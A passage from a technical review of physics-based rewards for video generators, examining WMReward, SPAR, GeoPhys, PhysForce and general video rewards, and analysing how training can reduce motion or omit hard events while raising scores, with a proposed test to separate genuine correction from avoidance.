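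The results for Wan2.2 14B also show that a low Dynamic Degree does not necessarily mean a generator is avoiding hard motion. It scored only 0.393 but fully performed the requested action in 34.4 per cent of cases, more than any other generator in the test. However, its videos are less still than those of the trained Causal Forcing, with successive frames differing more than three times as much by the flickering measure.

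The generator could avoid the hardest actions and still improve on average. The prompts range from seated rowing to jumping kicks, and the published results don't separate easy actions from hard ones. The overall completion rate could rise if the generator got better at rowing but stopped attempting the kicks. Huang and colleagues acknowledge isolated cases in which the trained generator suppressed movement or simplified a challenging action. The pace ratings would not necessarily reveal such cases, because a clip can be normally paced without showing the requested action. Raters found 88 per cent of the untrained generator's clips normally paced, although according to Gemini nearly half of its videos did not show the requested action at all.

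Huang and colleagues trained versions with only the kinematic, contact or dynamic score. For these they report an average over the VBench measures rather than Dynamic Degree itself, so the ablation doesn't show which part of the reward slowed the movement. All three versions had lower VideoPhy scores (3.74 to 3.91) than the untrained generator (4.06), while the combined reward reached 4.12 in the same number of steps. Each score alone therefore seems easier to exploit than the three together.

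Because a simulator reward may favour movements that are easy to execute, Huang and colleagues suggest adding a reward for completing the action or for larger movements. *FlowHMR* addresses the same risk by also rewarding agreement with the recorded movement, but a generator that works from text has no such recording. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* describes a system closer to the suggestion, from July 2026, which combines rewards for physical plausibility and consistent human motion with one for the amount of movement, judged by a vision-language model. A reward for completing the action would address avoidance more directly, since a generator can add movement without attempting the jumping kick.

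## WMReward and SPAR, which reward what a prediction model expects

PhyMotion's reward works only for human bodies, because the software has to fit a known body to the video, but a video-prediction model can score any scene. The model learns from large amounts of real footage to predict what happens next. Real events obey physics, so a physically possible video should be easier for it to predict than an impossible one. The score needs no simulator, reference video or human rating.

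WMReward and SPAR, the two main systems that use this idea, leave the generator's weights unchanged and use the score to choose among finished videos or to steer denoising. They matter for training because they show which videos such a reward would favour.

### The WMReward score

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues introduced WMReward in *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* in January 2026 and later presented it at CVPR. WMReward uses the V-JEPA 2 encoder to compare each video with a prediction made from the video's earlier frames. NewtonRewards' "mass" term uses the same encoder but compares each video with a simulated one.

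The software moves a window of 16 frames along the video in steps of eight. From the first eight frames of window $k$, V-JEPA 2's predictor estimates the features of the next eight, $\hat z_k$. The encoder then processes all 16 frames and returns the actual features of the last eight, $z_k$. The reward is the average cosine similarity over all $W$ windows:

$$r(x) = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{k=1}^{W} \cos(\hat z_k, z_k).$$

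(The published formula has one minus the cosine, which would reward bad predictions, but the text makes clear that closer matches earn more.)

The predictor produces one prediction even when several outcomes are possible. It is trained to minimise absolute error, which favours the median, so its prediction probably lies near the middle of the plausible outcomes. A correct but less typical outcome would then score lower, much as PISA's rewards favour typical fall times.

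Yuan and colleagues use the reward in two ways. In best-of-N selection, the generator makes $N$ videos and the software keeps the one with the highest reward. With $N=16$, that video's reward is on average at the 94th percentile of the generator's output. In guidance, the software estimates the finished video partway through denoising and shifts the process along the reward's gradient. Guidance targets the same reward-weighted distribution that Furuta and colleagues derived as the ideal result of preference training. Any bias in the reward should therefore also appear in training, and could grow there because training keeps moving the generator towards higher rewards.

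### Better physics scores, weaker prompt following

The best result came from MAGI-1, a generator with 24 billion weights, which continued three-second opening clips from Physics-IQ. Its score rose from 55.22 to 60.34 with best-of-16 selection, and to 62.00 when guidance was added. Guidance alone did not help (55.02), and adding it to selection raised the computing time from 16 to nearly 80 times that of a single video. When generators started from one image, selection raised Sora 2 from 42.30 to 46.43 and Wan2.2 from 38.26 to 44.39. Selecting with the vision-language model Qwen3-VL instead changed every score by less than a point.

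People preferred the physics of MAGI-1's WMReward videos in 54.9 or 58.7 per cent of the Physics-IQ comparisons, depending on how ties are treated. Yuan and colleagues say that the first figure leaves out ties and the second counts each tie as half a win. Counting ties as half wins can only bring a share closer to 50 per cent, so the two figures are probably swapped.

On 344 text prompts from VideoPhy, the share of MAGI-1's videos that passed on physics rose from 25.0 to 33.1 per cent, while the share that passed on agreement with the prompt fell from 54.4 to 44.8 per cent. Yuan and colleagues suggest that prompt agreement dropped because V-JEPA 2 never receives the prompt. In their study of 100 VideoPhy videos, people saw almost no change in prompt agreement for MAGI-1, so the drop may be smaller than the automatic scores indicate.

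A video that omits part of the requested action could well be easier to predict. The paper reports six VBench measures but not Dynamic Degree. MAGI-1's flickering score on the VideoPhy prompts rose from 98.08 to 98.54, which implies that successive frames differed about 24 per cent less. Reduced movement could be part of the reason, as with PhyMotion.

### Abrupt events

WMReward often failed to improve videos of sudden events, such as liquid overflowing from a bottle or a lit match making a balloon explode. Mirror reflections and siphons were also difficult. Yuan and colleagues note that V-JEPA 2 models weight and friction only to a limited extent.

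The reward may even penalize abrupt events. The moment a balloon bursts is hard to predict from the preceding eight frames, so a correct burst would lower the similarity in at least one window. A balloon that never bursts might match the prediction throughout.

Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, found this kind of bias in a controlled test. They simulated a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. In one version of each scene the ball stopped at platform height, which is correct above the platform but impossible above the opening. In the other version it kept falling. Across 256 variations, V-JEPA 2's average prediction error was higher for stopping in both scenes, so a ball that passed through the solid platform had a lower average error than one that landed on it.

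The test covers only one family of simulated scenes and measures absolute error rather than cosine similarity. But it suggests that a generator trained on prediction error could learn to show objects passing through obstacles, a more serious failure than the avoided collisions that PhysRVG's developers reported. V-JEPA 2 is also only modestly accurate at detecting impossible events. On IntPhys2, a benchmark of paired possible and impossible videos, it identified the impossible one 57.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 96.4 per cent for people.

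### SPAR's comparison with frozen clips

Prediction error also depends on what a scene looks like. A plain wall is easier to predict than a crowded table, whatever moves in front of it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPAR*, published in November, correct for this by comparing each video with frozen clips made from its own frames. The software repeats the first frame 16 times to make one clip and the middle frame 16 times to make another. If $E$ is the average prediction error (one minus the cosine similarity), the basic reward is

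$$B = E_{\text{frozen}} - E_{\text{video}} .$$

Suppose a prompt asks for a statue to turn on its base, and the generator makes two videos with these invented errors:

| | Error on the video | Error on its frozen clips | SPAR's basic reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statue hardly moves | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Statue turns | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

WMReward would choose the first video because its error is lower, while SPAR would choose the second because its movement is much easier to predict than its own frames held still. The paper shows a real example from Physics-IQ, in which WMReward chose a video of a largely static statue and SPAR chose one where the statue turned smoothly and cast a changing shadow.

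A completely still video gets a basic reward of zero, because each of its windows is identical to a frozen clip. Real movement seems to score higher. When Hristov and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2 on videos of physical interactions, its prediction error was no higher for the original than for the frozen versions in about 84 per cent of windows. In their calculation, the encoder processed the whole window first, so the share may differ for SPAR. Even so, the result shows that a frozen video is not always the easiest to predict, even without the correction.

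With the correction, $B$ also rises if the frozen clips become harder to predict, so a generator in training could get a higher reward by producing stranger individual frames without improving the movement.

The full reward also gives extra weight to the parts of the frame with the largest errors, includes a small term for how much a longer history helps predict changes in the features, and reduces the influence of the two worst of the five windows. In the average error, those two windows get a weight of 0.02 each, and the other three get 0.32 each. This prevents a correct but sudden event from ruining a video's score, but it could also let a brief violation, such as one ball passing through another, go mostly unpenalized.

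### Best-of-three results

The SPAR experiments include another selection method, GeoPhys, which Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026), in *GEOPHYS*, built from encoders trained on still images. Each frame becomes a point in an encoder's feature space, and a video becomes a path through it. Five measures describe how irregular the path is: variation in speed, average turning angle, variation in that angle, acceleration, and the error of a simple linear prediction. With best-of-16 selection on MAGI-1, GeoPhys raised the Physics-IQ score from 50.01 to 64.50, compared with 62.29 for WMReward. Across the selection methods, Dynamic Degree fell as the Physics-IQ score rose, with a correlation of about −0.87. Internò and colleagues interpret this as the removal of spurious motion. But a still video has no acceleration and no variation in speed, so it gets the best possible value on both measures.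 GeoPhys also can't distinguish a video from the same video played backwards, and would score a glass reassembling itself the same as one that shatters. (*Proprio* avoids a separate encoder altogether and scores videos by the generator's own denoising error.)

Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on the same three videos per prompt from MiniMax-H3, a 2026 generator. The VideoPhy-2 column gives the percentage of videos on the hard subset that GPT-6 Sol judged to pass.

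| Selection | Physics-IQ Verified | PhyGenBench | VideoPhy-2, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (average of the three) | 40.59 | 62.08 | 59.81 |
| GeoPhys | 42.62 | 63.75 | 58.33 |
| WMReward | 42.88 | 61.88 | 61.11 |
| SPAR, basic reward | 43.49 | 64.17 | 60.56 |
| SPAR, frozen clips only | 40.75 | 63.75 | 62.78 |
| SPAR, no frozen clips | 43.85 | 62.08 | 61.11 |
| SPAR, full | 44.47 | 65.00 | 62.78 |

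SPAR has the highest score in each column, but its lead over WMReward on VideoPhy-2 is only three videos out of 180. On Physics-IQ Verified, SPAR leads WMReward by 1.6 points. About 0.6 of those points come from the frozen-clip correction and the rest from the other refinements.

The "frozen clips only" row gives results for ranking videos by only the part of the reward that comes from their repeated frames, which contains no information about motion. This ranking matched the full method on VideoPhy-2, so the gain there is not evidence that SPAR detects better motion. It gave almost no improvement on Physics-IQ Verified, which compares movement with real footage, so the Physics-IQ result is better evidence for the method.

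The results also depend on the judge. VideoPhy-2's own judge passed 7.96 per cent of the unselected videos, while GPT-6 Sol passed 59.81 per cent of them. VideoPhy-2's judge still ranked SPAR above WMReward, with 17 passes to 13. When GPT-6 Sol took over two of PhyGenBench's three checks, GeoPhys came first with 55.63, followed by SPAR with 55.21 and WMReward with 54.17.

Some of SPAR's advantage may come from settings that happen to suit MiniMax-H3. With the same settings on Wan2.2 5B, SPAR scored 31.62 on Physics-IQ Verified when selecting the best of three candidates, compared with 31.66 for WMReward and 32.16 for GeoPhys. With seven candidates, SPAR led again, scoring 33.76 to WMReward's 33.48.

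People saw little difference between SPAR and WMReward. On 15 scenes, they rated the physical plausibility of SPAR's choices at 4.08 out of 5, WMReward's at 4.00 and an unselected MiniMax-H3 video at 3.66. They rated how fully the requested event took place at 4.21 for WMReward's choices and 3.84 without selection, so on this small sample WMReward's choices did not generally avoid the action, despite the static statue.

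### Training on prediction error

Training can move a generator much further towards easily predicted videos than selecting from three or 16 candidates can. In *PhysForce*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in November with a generator that shows how a scene responds to a push or to wind. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained it for 55 updates with DiffusionNFT, the method used for PhyMotion. The reward was the negative of the prediction error from V-JEPA 2.1, a newer version of the encoder. The reward stage used 100 real clips filmed with a fixed camera.

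Xu and colleagues warn that static videos can exploit this reward, so they add two safeguards. A separate network gives more weight to the parts of the scene that change, so a still background can't dominate the score. A gate excludes videos with too much flicker or poor image quality, and those with less than 60 or more than 150 per cent of the starting generator's movement. The gate left too few usable videos in 40 per cent of the groups, and training skipped those groups.

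The table shows the average movement in the area affected by the force, in pixels per frame:

| Training | New scenes | Familiar scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reward stage | 2.063 | 1.308 |
| Error averaged over the whole frame, with gate | 1.540 | 1.245 |
| Error weighted towards changing areas, no gate | 2.205 | 1.360 |
| Full method | 2.488 | 1.447 |
| Full method without the real clips | 0.892 | 0.467 |

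When the error was averaged over the whole frame, as in WMReward, movement fell by 25 per cent on new scenes and 5 per cent on familiar ones. The gate was active, but it allows a fall of up to 40 per cent. Giving the changing areas more weight prevented the decline even without the gate, so the still background was probably the main cause. But when Xu and colleagues left out the real clips, movement fell by more than half on both sets of scenes, even with the weighting and the gate in place.

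More movement is not necessarily more correct, so the comparison with simulated references on the familiar scenes also matters. A weighted measure of overlap between the moving areas rose from 0.538 before the reward stage to 0.614 with the full method. With the whole-frame error it was 0.545, so the small loss of movement in that version did not bring the score below its starting value. Without the real clips it dropped to 0.365.

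Collisions remained a problem even with the full method. In one published failure, a yellow ball starts to roll before the red ball reaches it. Xu and colleagues point out that the method does not enforce momentum conservation or contact, and that existing datasets contain few such complex interactions.

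## Whether trained generators avoid hard motion

In the PhysForce example, viewers can see the mistake because the ball starts to roll before anything has hit it. A generator can also keep its score high by never showing the collision, which leaves no such mistake to see. There is good evidence that some physics rewards lead to this kind of avoidance, mostly through slower movement. It is much less clear how often trained generators replace a hard event with an easy one.

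### Four ways to leave out an event

A generator prompted to show a ball knocking over a stack of cups could avoid the impact in four ways, and detecting each one requires a different measurement.

| Behaviour | What the video shows | What would reveal it | Evidence after training on a physics reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing | The ball hangs in the air or never leaves its place | Any measure of movement | Some nearly static robot videos in *EVA* |
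| Slowing | The ball drifts towards the cups and may not arrive before the clip ends | Its speed compared with that of a real or simulated ball | NewtonRewards and PhyMotion |
| Replacement | The ball rolls past the cups | A check that the ball touches the cups | PhysRVG's developers, on their unweighted reward |
| Removal | The ball vanishes on the way | The share of frames in which a tracker still finds it | NewtonRewards with its acceleration penalty alone |

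The evidence that trained generators avoid hard motion is strongest for NewtonRewards, which reports a measured loss of speed. It is mixed for PhyMotion, because more videos also showed the full action after training. For PhysRVG, the evidence is mainly a few published examples.

Replacement is the hardest of the four behaviours to notice, because the ball keeps moving. There is also the least evidence for it, perhaps because few researchers have looked for it.

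Some generators avoid hard motion even without reward training. In the PISA tests, several of these generators often left the object hanging in mid-air. A still object in a trained generator's video therefore doesn't prove that the reward caused the stillness. Only a comparison with the same generator before training can show whether it did.

### Why a missing event scores well

Most of these rewards lower the score for each visible error, such as a change in acceleration, a sliding foot or a frame that differs from a model's prediction. A video that leaves out the requested event avoids these penalties, so it scores as well as one that shows the event correctly, unless the reward also checks that the event took place.

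A hypothetical example shows how misleading the resulting score can be. A generator makes 100 clips of the ball and the cups. Before training, 80 clips show the impact, 20 of them correctly. After training, 40 clips show the impact, 20 of them correctly. The last column gives a different outcome, in which training did correct the physics.

| | Before training | After, with avoidance | After, with correction |
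|---|---|---|---|
| Impact shown correctly | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Impact shown with an error | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| No impact | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Clips without a visible error | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| Correct share of the impacts shown | 25% | 50% | 75% |

The number of clips without an error doubles from 40 to 80 in both outcomes, so a reward that only counts errors is the same for both. With avoidance, however, the generator produces the same number of correct impacts as before. The share of impacts that are correct still doubles, from 25 to 50 per cent, because the generator attempts fewer of the impacts it used to get wrong.

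The formula that Furuta and colleagues derived for ideal training multiplies each video's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, so correct clips and clips without an impact become more common in the same proportion. If the factor is six times as large for clips without an error as for clips with one, the numbers in the first column become 40 correct, 20 wrong and 40 without an impact, which doubles both kinds of error-free clip. The avoidance column is worse than this ideal, but a real generator could produce those numbers if leaving out the impact is easier to learn than rendering it.

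Harder events turn out worse even in the ideal case. Suppose that only 1 clip in 100 shows the impact correctly, 79 show it wrongly and 20 leave it out. Suppose also that training makes both correct clips and clips without an impact 20 times as likely relative to wrong ones. Correct clips then rise to about 4 in 100, but clips without an impact rise to about 80, so three quarters of all impacts disappear. The harder the event, the fewer correct clips there are to reinforce, and the more training favors leaving the event out.

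### Stillness and the Physics-IQ score

Comparing a generated video with a recording should penalize freezing, and PISA's rewards caused no motion collapse in the later test on newer generators. But a November 2026 study found that a lack of motion can raise a video's score even when it is compared with a recording.

Li and Wang (2026), in *What One Sample Cannot See*, studied Physics-IQ, the benchmark of filmed experiments, without training any models. Using five image-to-video generators, they compared videos made in two denoising steps with videos made in the usual 35 or 50. The two-step videos are visibly worse, with blurred objects that stop moving early, but CogVideoX scored higher with two steps than with 50 (0.356 against 0.301). That is 5.5 points on the usual 100-point scale, about as much as MAGI-1 gained when WMReward chose the best of 16 videos.

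The explanation lies partly in how the benchmark treats frames without movement. For each frame, it marks the pixels that move and measures the overlap (IoU) between the generated and recorded marks. If nothing moves in either video, the frame counts as a perfect match and scores 1. Let $p$ be the probability that something moves in a given frame of the recording, and let $J$ be the overlap that a moving video would achieve if it does. Staying still then earns $1-p$ on average, and moving earns $pJ$. Stillness is the better choice whenever

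$$p < \frac{1}{1+J} .$$

If the overlap were 0.3, a generator should move an object only if it assigns a probability of at least 77 per cent to the object moving in the recording.

Li and Wang split the 66 scenes by how much their recordings moved, to see where CogVideoX's gain came from. In 19 scenes, the recording was still for at least half of the frames. The score rose by 0.190 in these scenes, which is enough to account for the whole average gain of 0.055, and they detected no gain in the 47 more active scenes. In the active scenes, the two-step videos from four of the generators missed real movement in 26 to 42 per cent of frames, compared with 8 to 10 per cent with the full number of steps.

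Removing movement is sometimes a real improvement. In the still scenes, the full-step videos moved in about half of the frames in which the recording was at rest. But the benchmark gives the same credit to a video that never moves. When Li and Wang repeated the opening frame for a whole clip, it scored within the range of the full-step generators in the still scenes.

Their remedy is to draw two videos, $x_1$ and $x_2$, from the same opening frame and compare them with each other as well as with the recording $y$. For a distance $d$, the new measure is

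$$\tfrac12\big[d(x_1,y)+d(x_2,y)\big] - \tfrac12\, d(x_1,x_2),$$

where lower is better. The last term gives credit for variety, so a generator no longer gains by always choosing the same safe outcome. On a score built from this measure, all five generators did worse with two steps, and CogVideoX fell from 0.737 to 0.607. The reward with which Li and Chen preserved the spread of landing times in the PISA tests uses a similar comparison between generated videos.

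These results concern the number of denoising steps, so they do not show that any physics reward has exploited Physics-IQ. But they make some earlier gains harder to interpret, such as those in the GeoPhys experiments, where Dynamic Degree fell as the Physics-IQ score rose. Separate results for still and active scenes would help show whether the lost movement was spurious.

### Motion loss under general video rewards

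The largest documented losses of movement come from rewards for visual appeal, smoothness or agreement with a prompt, rather than physics. These results are relevant here because they show how much movement training can remove when the reward does not require any, and because some of the same judges are used to evaluate physics-trained generators.

The bias can begin with the people who label the training data. Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *DenseDPO* that annotators who compare two videos made from different random noise tend to prefer the one with less motion, because it usually has fewer visual artefacts. DPO training then reinforces low motion along with clean images. DenseDPO avoids this by adding noise to one real video and having the generator restore it in different ways. The resulting videos have roughly the same motion, so motion has little effect on the annotators'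 choice. Annotators also judge short segments instead of the whole clip.

Automatic judges can have a much stronger bias. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, tested this in November on software that edits existing footage, for example by changing a walker's clothes. For each edited video, they made three altered copies of the same length. One showed every second frame twice, another showed every fourth frame four times, and the last repeated the opening frame throughout. A reward combining agreement with the instruction, similarity to the original footage and smoothness scored one of the altered copies highest in 97 per cent of cases. Without the smoothness part, it did so in 62 per cent.

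The judge from *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* gave higher overall scores to videos with repeated frames in 76 per cent of cases, and higher motion-quality scores in 98 per cent. The same motion-quality score rose slightly after training in PhyMotion's evaluation, but since repeated frames can raise it, the increase is not evidence against a slowdown.

People chose the original over the copy with doubled frames in 96 per cent of votes. This does not contradict the finding about annotators in DenseDPO, because the altered copies moved in visible jerks and had no fewer artefacts than the originals, whereas a calm video made from new noise may look cleaner.

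Li and colleagues then optimised the combined reward in two ways. Adjusting only a clip's starting noise, with the generator's weights fixed, reduced movement by 55 per cent. Fine-tuning an editing model called UniVideo with the reward's gradient reduced it by 28 per cent across all videos and by 61 per cent across those that had contained real motion. The group with real motion was probably tiny. The paper reports that a new reward preserved motion better than the old one on every video in that group, with a p-value of 0.016, which is what six out of six would give.

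On CogVideoX-2b, however, the same reward increased movement by 19 per cent over eight videos, while two other rewards reduced it by 42 and 88 per cent. Whether movement falls evidently depends on the generator as well as the reward.

A larger experiment from October 2026 suggests that the more a training method raises a reward, the more movement it may remove. In *GraftOOD*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) trained the 1.3-billion-weight version of Wan2.1 to score higher on HPSv3, a model that predicts which still images people prefer. The reward is the average HPSv3 score of the best 30 per cent of a video's frames, so it does not measure motion. The table also gives two scores from the judge in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*.

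| Training | HPSv3 (the reward) | Motion quality | Agreement with prompt | Dynamic Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.70 | −0.34 | −0.66 | 48.61 |
| Flash-GRPO | 5.11 | −0.43 | −0.59 | 28.67 |
| DiffusionNFT | 7.23 | 0.21 | −0.51 | 14.24 |
| FlowAWR | 8.10 | 0.47 | −0.65 | 4.86 |
| FlowAWR with outside videos | 7.32 | −0.07 | −0.45 | 44.41 |

Flash-GRPO is a form of GRPO that needs less compute, and FlowAWR is related to DiffusionNFT, the method PhyMotion uses. With FlowAWR alone, the reward rose the most and fewer than 5 per cent of the videos still counted as dynamic. The score for agreement with the prompt hardly changed, although prompts such as a cat running over snow call for movement. The motion-quality score was highest for the stillest set of videos. A developer could not have told from either score that the videos had almost stopped moving.

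When Fu and colleagues used the motion-quality score as the reward, the score rose but Dynamic Degree fell. Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a similar result in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* when they trained on all three scores from the same judge (prompt agreement, motion quality and visual quality). Dynamic Degree dropped from 54.17 to 2.78.

These collapses are far more severe than any reported for a complete physics-reward system, including PhyMotion. But with general rewards, collapse can occur even when the reward has "motion" in its name, and many physics rewards include a learned judge of the same type.

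### Rewards for movement

The most obvious remedy is to pay the generator for movement. Choi and colleagues added a reward based on RAFT's optical flow. For eight pairs of neighbouring frames, they average the largest 5 per cent of displacements, which gives a value $m_k$ for each pair. The reward is

$$R = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=1}^{8} \min\!\Big(\frac{m_k}{\tau},\,1\Big),$$

where $\tau$ is 11.25 pixels for their Wan2.1 videos. The upper limit matters, because without one the generator could keep raising the reward by making everything move faster.

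Training with a mixture of prompt agreement, motion quality and HPSv3 had lowered Dynamic Degree from 54.17 to 5.56, and adding the movement reward raised it to 75.00. This gain is less impressive because the reward is nearly a copy of the test. Dynamic Degree uses the same largest displacements and almost the same threshold. The experiment shows that a generator can learn to exceed the threshold, but it did not test whether the additional movement is physically correct.

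For SkyReels, an image-to-video generator, Choi and colleagues used a stricter version of the movement reward. It subtracts the median displacement in the frame, so camera movement adds little to the reward. The reward grows as the remaining displacement rises from 3 to 5 pixels and shrinks to zero at 8, which penalises excessive movement as well as too little. Their own training method raised Dynamic Degree from 64.63 to 72.36, but with the same mixture of rewards, DiffusionNFT lowered it to 47.56 and RAM to 51.22. Including a movement reward therefore does not guarantee that movement survives, since the other rewards can outweigh it. Fu and colleagues also found that adding a movement reward based on RAFT to HPSv3 slowed the decline in movement but did not prevent it.

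Physically wrong motion can increase the amount of movement in a video. For example, a ball that passes through a wall travels further than one that stops at it. In the GraftOOD experiments, a version of Flash-GRPO trained with outside videos had the highest Dynamic Degree, 58.26, well above that of untrained Wan2.1. But in one published example, a scene of animals playing basketball, a character visibly deforms, and Fu and colleagues suggest that such deformation may have inflated the score.

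Li and colleagues addressed part of this problem by training a better judge for edited video. Its input includes the differences between successive frames, and its training examples include clips with repeated frames and clips in which every frame has a small random shift and rotation. When trained without the shaken clips, the judge scored the real clip above a shaken one only 53 per cent of the time, little better than guessing, compared with every time when they were included. Fine-tuning with this judge increased the amount of movement by only 1 per cent on UniVideo's videos with real motion and 9 per cent on CogVideoX-2b.

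This is a good result for preserving movement, but in video editing, unlike most video generation, the original footage already contains the right motion and the generator only has to keep it. A judge that can detect repeated frames and random shaking may still accept a smooth, lively video in which the ball rolls past the cups.

### Keeping real or outside videos in the training

Another approach keeps the reward unchanged and mixes example videos into training, so that the generator keeps learning from footage in which things move. Fu and colleagues did this in the last row of the table above. In one sixth of the groups, they replaced four of the generator's eight videos with outside videos, including some by Kling, Veo 3.1 and Sora 2. The generator was trained to imitate these videos, which made up only about 8 per cent of all training videos. Dynamic Degree was 44.41 instead of 4.86,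 and the generator kept about three quarters of its gain in HPSv3.

The balance between motion and HPSv3 score depends on the share of groups that include outside videos. With outside videos in half of the groups, Dynamic Degree reached 48.68, the same as before training, but HPSv3 fell to 6.68. The method was tested on a reward for visual appeal, and all the outside videos came from other generators, so their physics may be wrong too. For physics rewards, the best evidence comes from PhysForce, where movement fell by more than half without the real clips. The two experiments have little in common apart from their use of example videos, so their agreement is more convincing.

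Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT*, also combine a reward with imitation of real footage, and their work began with a failure much like that of NewtonRewards. If an object keeps its brightness as it moves, then the brightness $I$ at each point of the image should satisfy

$$\frac{\partial I}{\partial t} + \mathbf{u}\cdot\nabla I = 0,$$

where $\mathbf{u}$ is the optical flow. A completely still video satisfies this perfectly, because nothing changes and nothing moves. When Ye and colleagues trained a generator to minimise the left-hand side, its videos became blurry and static.

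They still use the residual, but now a separate network learns from maps of it to distinguish real videos from generated ones. A second network does the same with the paths of tracked points. The reward rises as a video more closely resembles real footage in these respects, so freezing no longer automatically gets the best score. Both networks continue to learn as the generator changes, which makes it harder for the generator to exploit a fixed weakness.

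On Stable Video Diffusion, an older image-to-video generator, SHIFT preserved the amount of movement. Motion Score was 4.39 before training and 4.40 afterwards, compared with 4.34 after DenseDPO. But movement is easier to preserve when training changes a generator little, and SHIFT changed little else either. The average VBench score rose from 84.41 to 84.69, and the statistical distance from real footage was practically unchanged.

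Ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward, reduced the Motion Score from 4.39 to 2.69. On Wan2.2 5B, trained on real clips of deforming objects, it reduced the score from 2.96 to 1.94. A generator can therefore lose movement before the reward stage begins. However, fine-tuning raised Dynamic Degree in the experiments by Du and colleagues and by Li and Chen. Since most physics-reward systems start with fine-tuning, their developers would need to measure movement after each stage to know which one caused a loss.

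Rewarding the event itself is a more direct way to prevent avoidance. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* describes a video generator for robotics whose reward mixture includes a reward for completing the task. With this reward, a clip of a robot arm that moves smoothly but never reaches for the cup can't get a full score. In the example of the 100 clips, such a reward would lower the score of the clips without an impact, which a count of errors doesn't do. The generator also has a new architecture and a training set with a lot of robot footage, so comparisons with other generators can't show how much the reward mixture contributed. The reward also depends on how well the judge can recognise that the task is complete.

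### A test that would tell correction from avoidance

To find out whether training has corrected a generator's physics, one would have to measure three things before and after training: how often the requested event takes place, how fast it happens, and how often it is correct when it does take place. If $s$ is the share of clips that show the event and $q$ is the share of those that show it correctly, then the share of all clips with a correct event is

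$$s \times q .$$

In the cups example, the product is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 before training and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 after avoidance, so there is no gain. After correction, it is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60.

Speed needs to be measured separately because an event can take place and look right but happen in slow motion. For falls, the acceleration implied by the height and fall time can be compared with gravitational acceleration. Human movement has no single correct speed, so raters can judge its pace, as they did for PhyMotion.

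The prompts should be the same before and after training, and results for easy and hard events should be reported separately so that gains on easy events don't hide avoidance of hard ones. Using the same starting noise would also help, because each failed clip could then be compared with its counterpart after training. In the avoidance example, the number of clips with a wrong impact falls by 40 and the number with no impact rises by 40. If the generator corrects the motion instead, those 40 clips show correct impacts. Counting the clips with correct, wrong and no impact distinguishes these two outcomes, which an average score can't do.

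Judges who don't know which version of the generator made each clip should first decide whether the event happened, and only then whether it was correct. People would be preferable to a vision-language model for at least part of the sample. The sample must also be large enough to distinguish improvement from chance. With 100 clips, a true share of 20 per cent has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so a rise from 20 to 25 correct events would be very weak evidence of improvement.

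PhyMotion comes closest to testing whether trained generators avoid hard motion. It reports figures for completed actions and for pace, but not how many of the completed actions were physically correct. For collisions, the impact matching in *IMPACT* would provide much of what is missing.

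## How much of the reported gain comes from the physics reward

The physics reward is only one possible reason a generator shows more correct events after training. Training usually also adds new footage, and some tests make the improvement look larger than it is. The table lists the main trained systems with their scores before and after training. The column for the most independent test gives the published result from the test that has least in common with the reward.

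| System | Base model | Reward | Training | Gain over untrained base | Gain over fine-tuning | Most independent test | Human test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furuta and colleagues | Own generator, 3B weights | Gemini's verdict | DPO | Accepted videos 18.1 → 28.1% | 13.4 → 28.1% | People's verdicts | The same figures |
| PISA | Open-Sora 1.2 | Match with a simulated fall (flow) | Reward gradient | Trajectory error 0.175 → 0.067 | 0.076 → 0.067 | Implied gravity, Wan 5B: 1.81 → 4.07 m/s² | – |
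| NewtonRewards | Open-Sora 1.2 | Constant acceleration, V-JEPA 2 match | Reward gradient | – | Trajectory error 0.1098 → 0.0962 | Real falls: 4.15% better than fine-tuning | – |
| PhysMaster, varied scenes | Image-to-video generator | Human rankings | DPO | VideoPhy physics 0.29 → 0.40 | 0.33 → 0.40 | VideoPhy | Preferred to two earlier versions in 67–71% of cases |
| PhysCorr | Wan2.1 14B | PhysicsRM | DPO | VBench2 mechanics 60.87 → 62.59 | – | VBench2 | – |
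| PhysHPO | CogVideoX-5B | Real footage preferred | DPO | VideoPhy 39.6 → 45.9% | – | PhyGenBench 0.45 → 0.61 | – |
| PhyGDPO | Wan2.1 14B | Real footage preferred, weights from a judge | Groupwise DPO | VideoPhy-2 0.129 → 0.163 | 0.128 → 0.141 (1.3B version) | PhyGenBench 0.40 → 0.55 | 86.5% preferred it to the base |
| PhysRVG | Wan2.2 5B | Distance from a recorded path | GRPO | Path error 162.78 → 15.03 | 46.27 → 15.03 | VideoPhy-2 ratings rose | – |
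| Meng and colleagues | Wan2.1 1.3B | Qwen3-VL with flow and depth | Weighted DPO | VideoPhy-2 physics 3.675 → 3.775 | 3.743 → 3.775 | VideoPhy-2 | – |
| PhyMotion | Causal Forcing | Scores for a simulated body | DiffusionNFT | VideoPhy physics 4.06 → 4.29 | – | VideoPhy | Wins about 60% against the base |
| PhysForce | Generator steered by forces | V-JEPA 2.1 prediction error | DiffusionNFT | – | Overlap of moving areas 0.538 → 0.614 | Overlap with simulated references | – |

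(For errors, lower is better. A dash means that no figure is available.)

Percentages calculated from these figures cannot be ranked against one another, because an error can fall by at most 100 per cent, whereas a low pass rate can multiply. With PhyGDPO, passes on VideoPhy-2's hard prompts rose from 2 to 9 out of 180. Those seven extra passes are a 350 per cent increase in passes but a 4 per cent fall in failures. PhysRVG reduced its path error by 91 per cent, but part of that reduction probably came from giving the generator five opening frames instead of one image.

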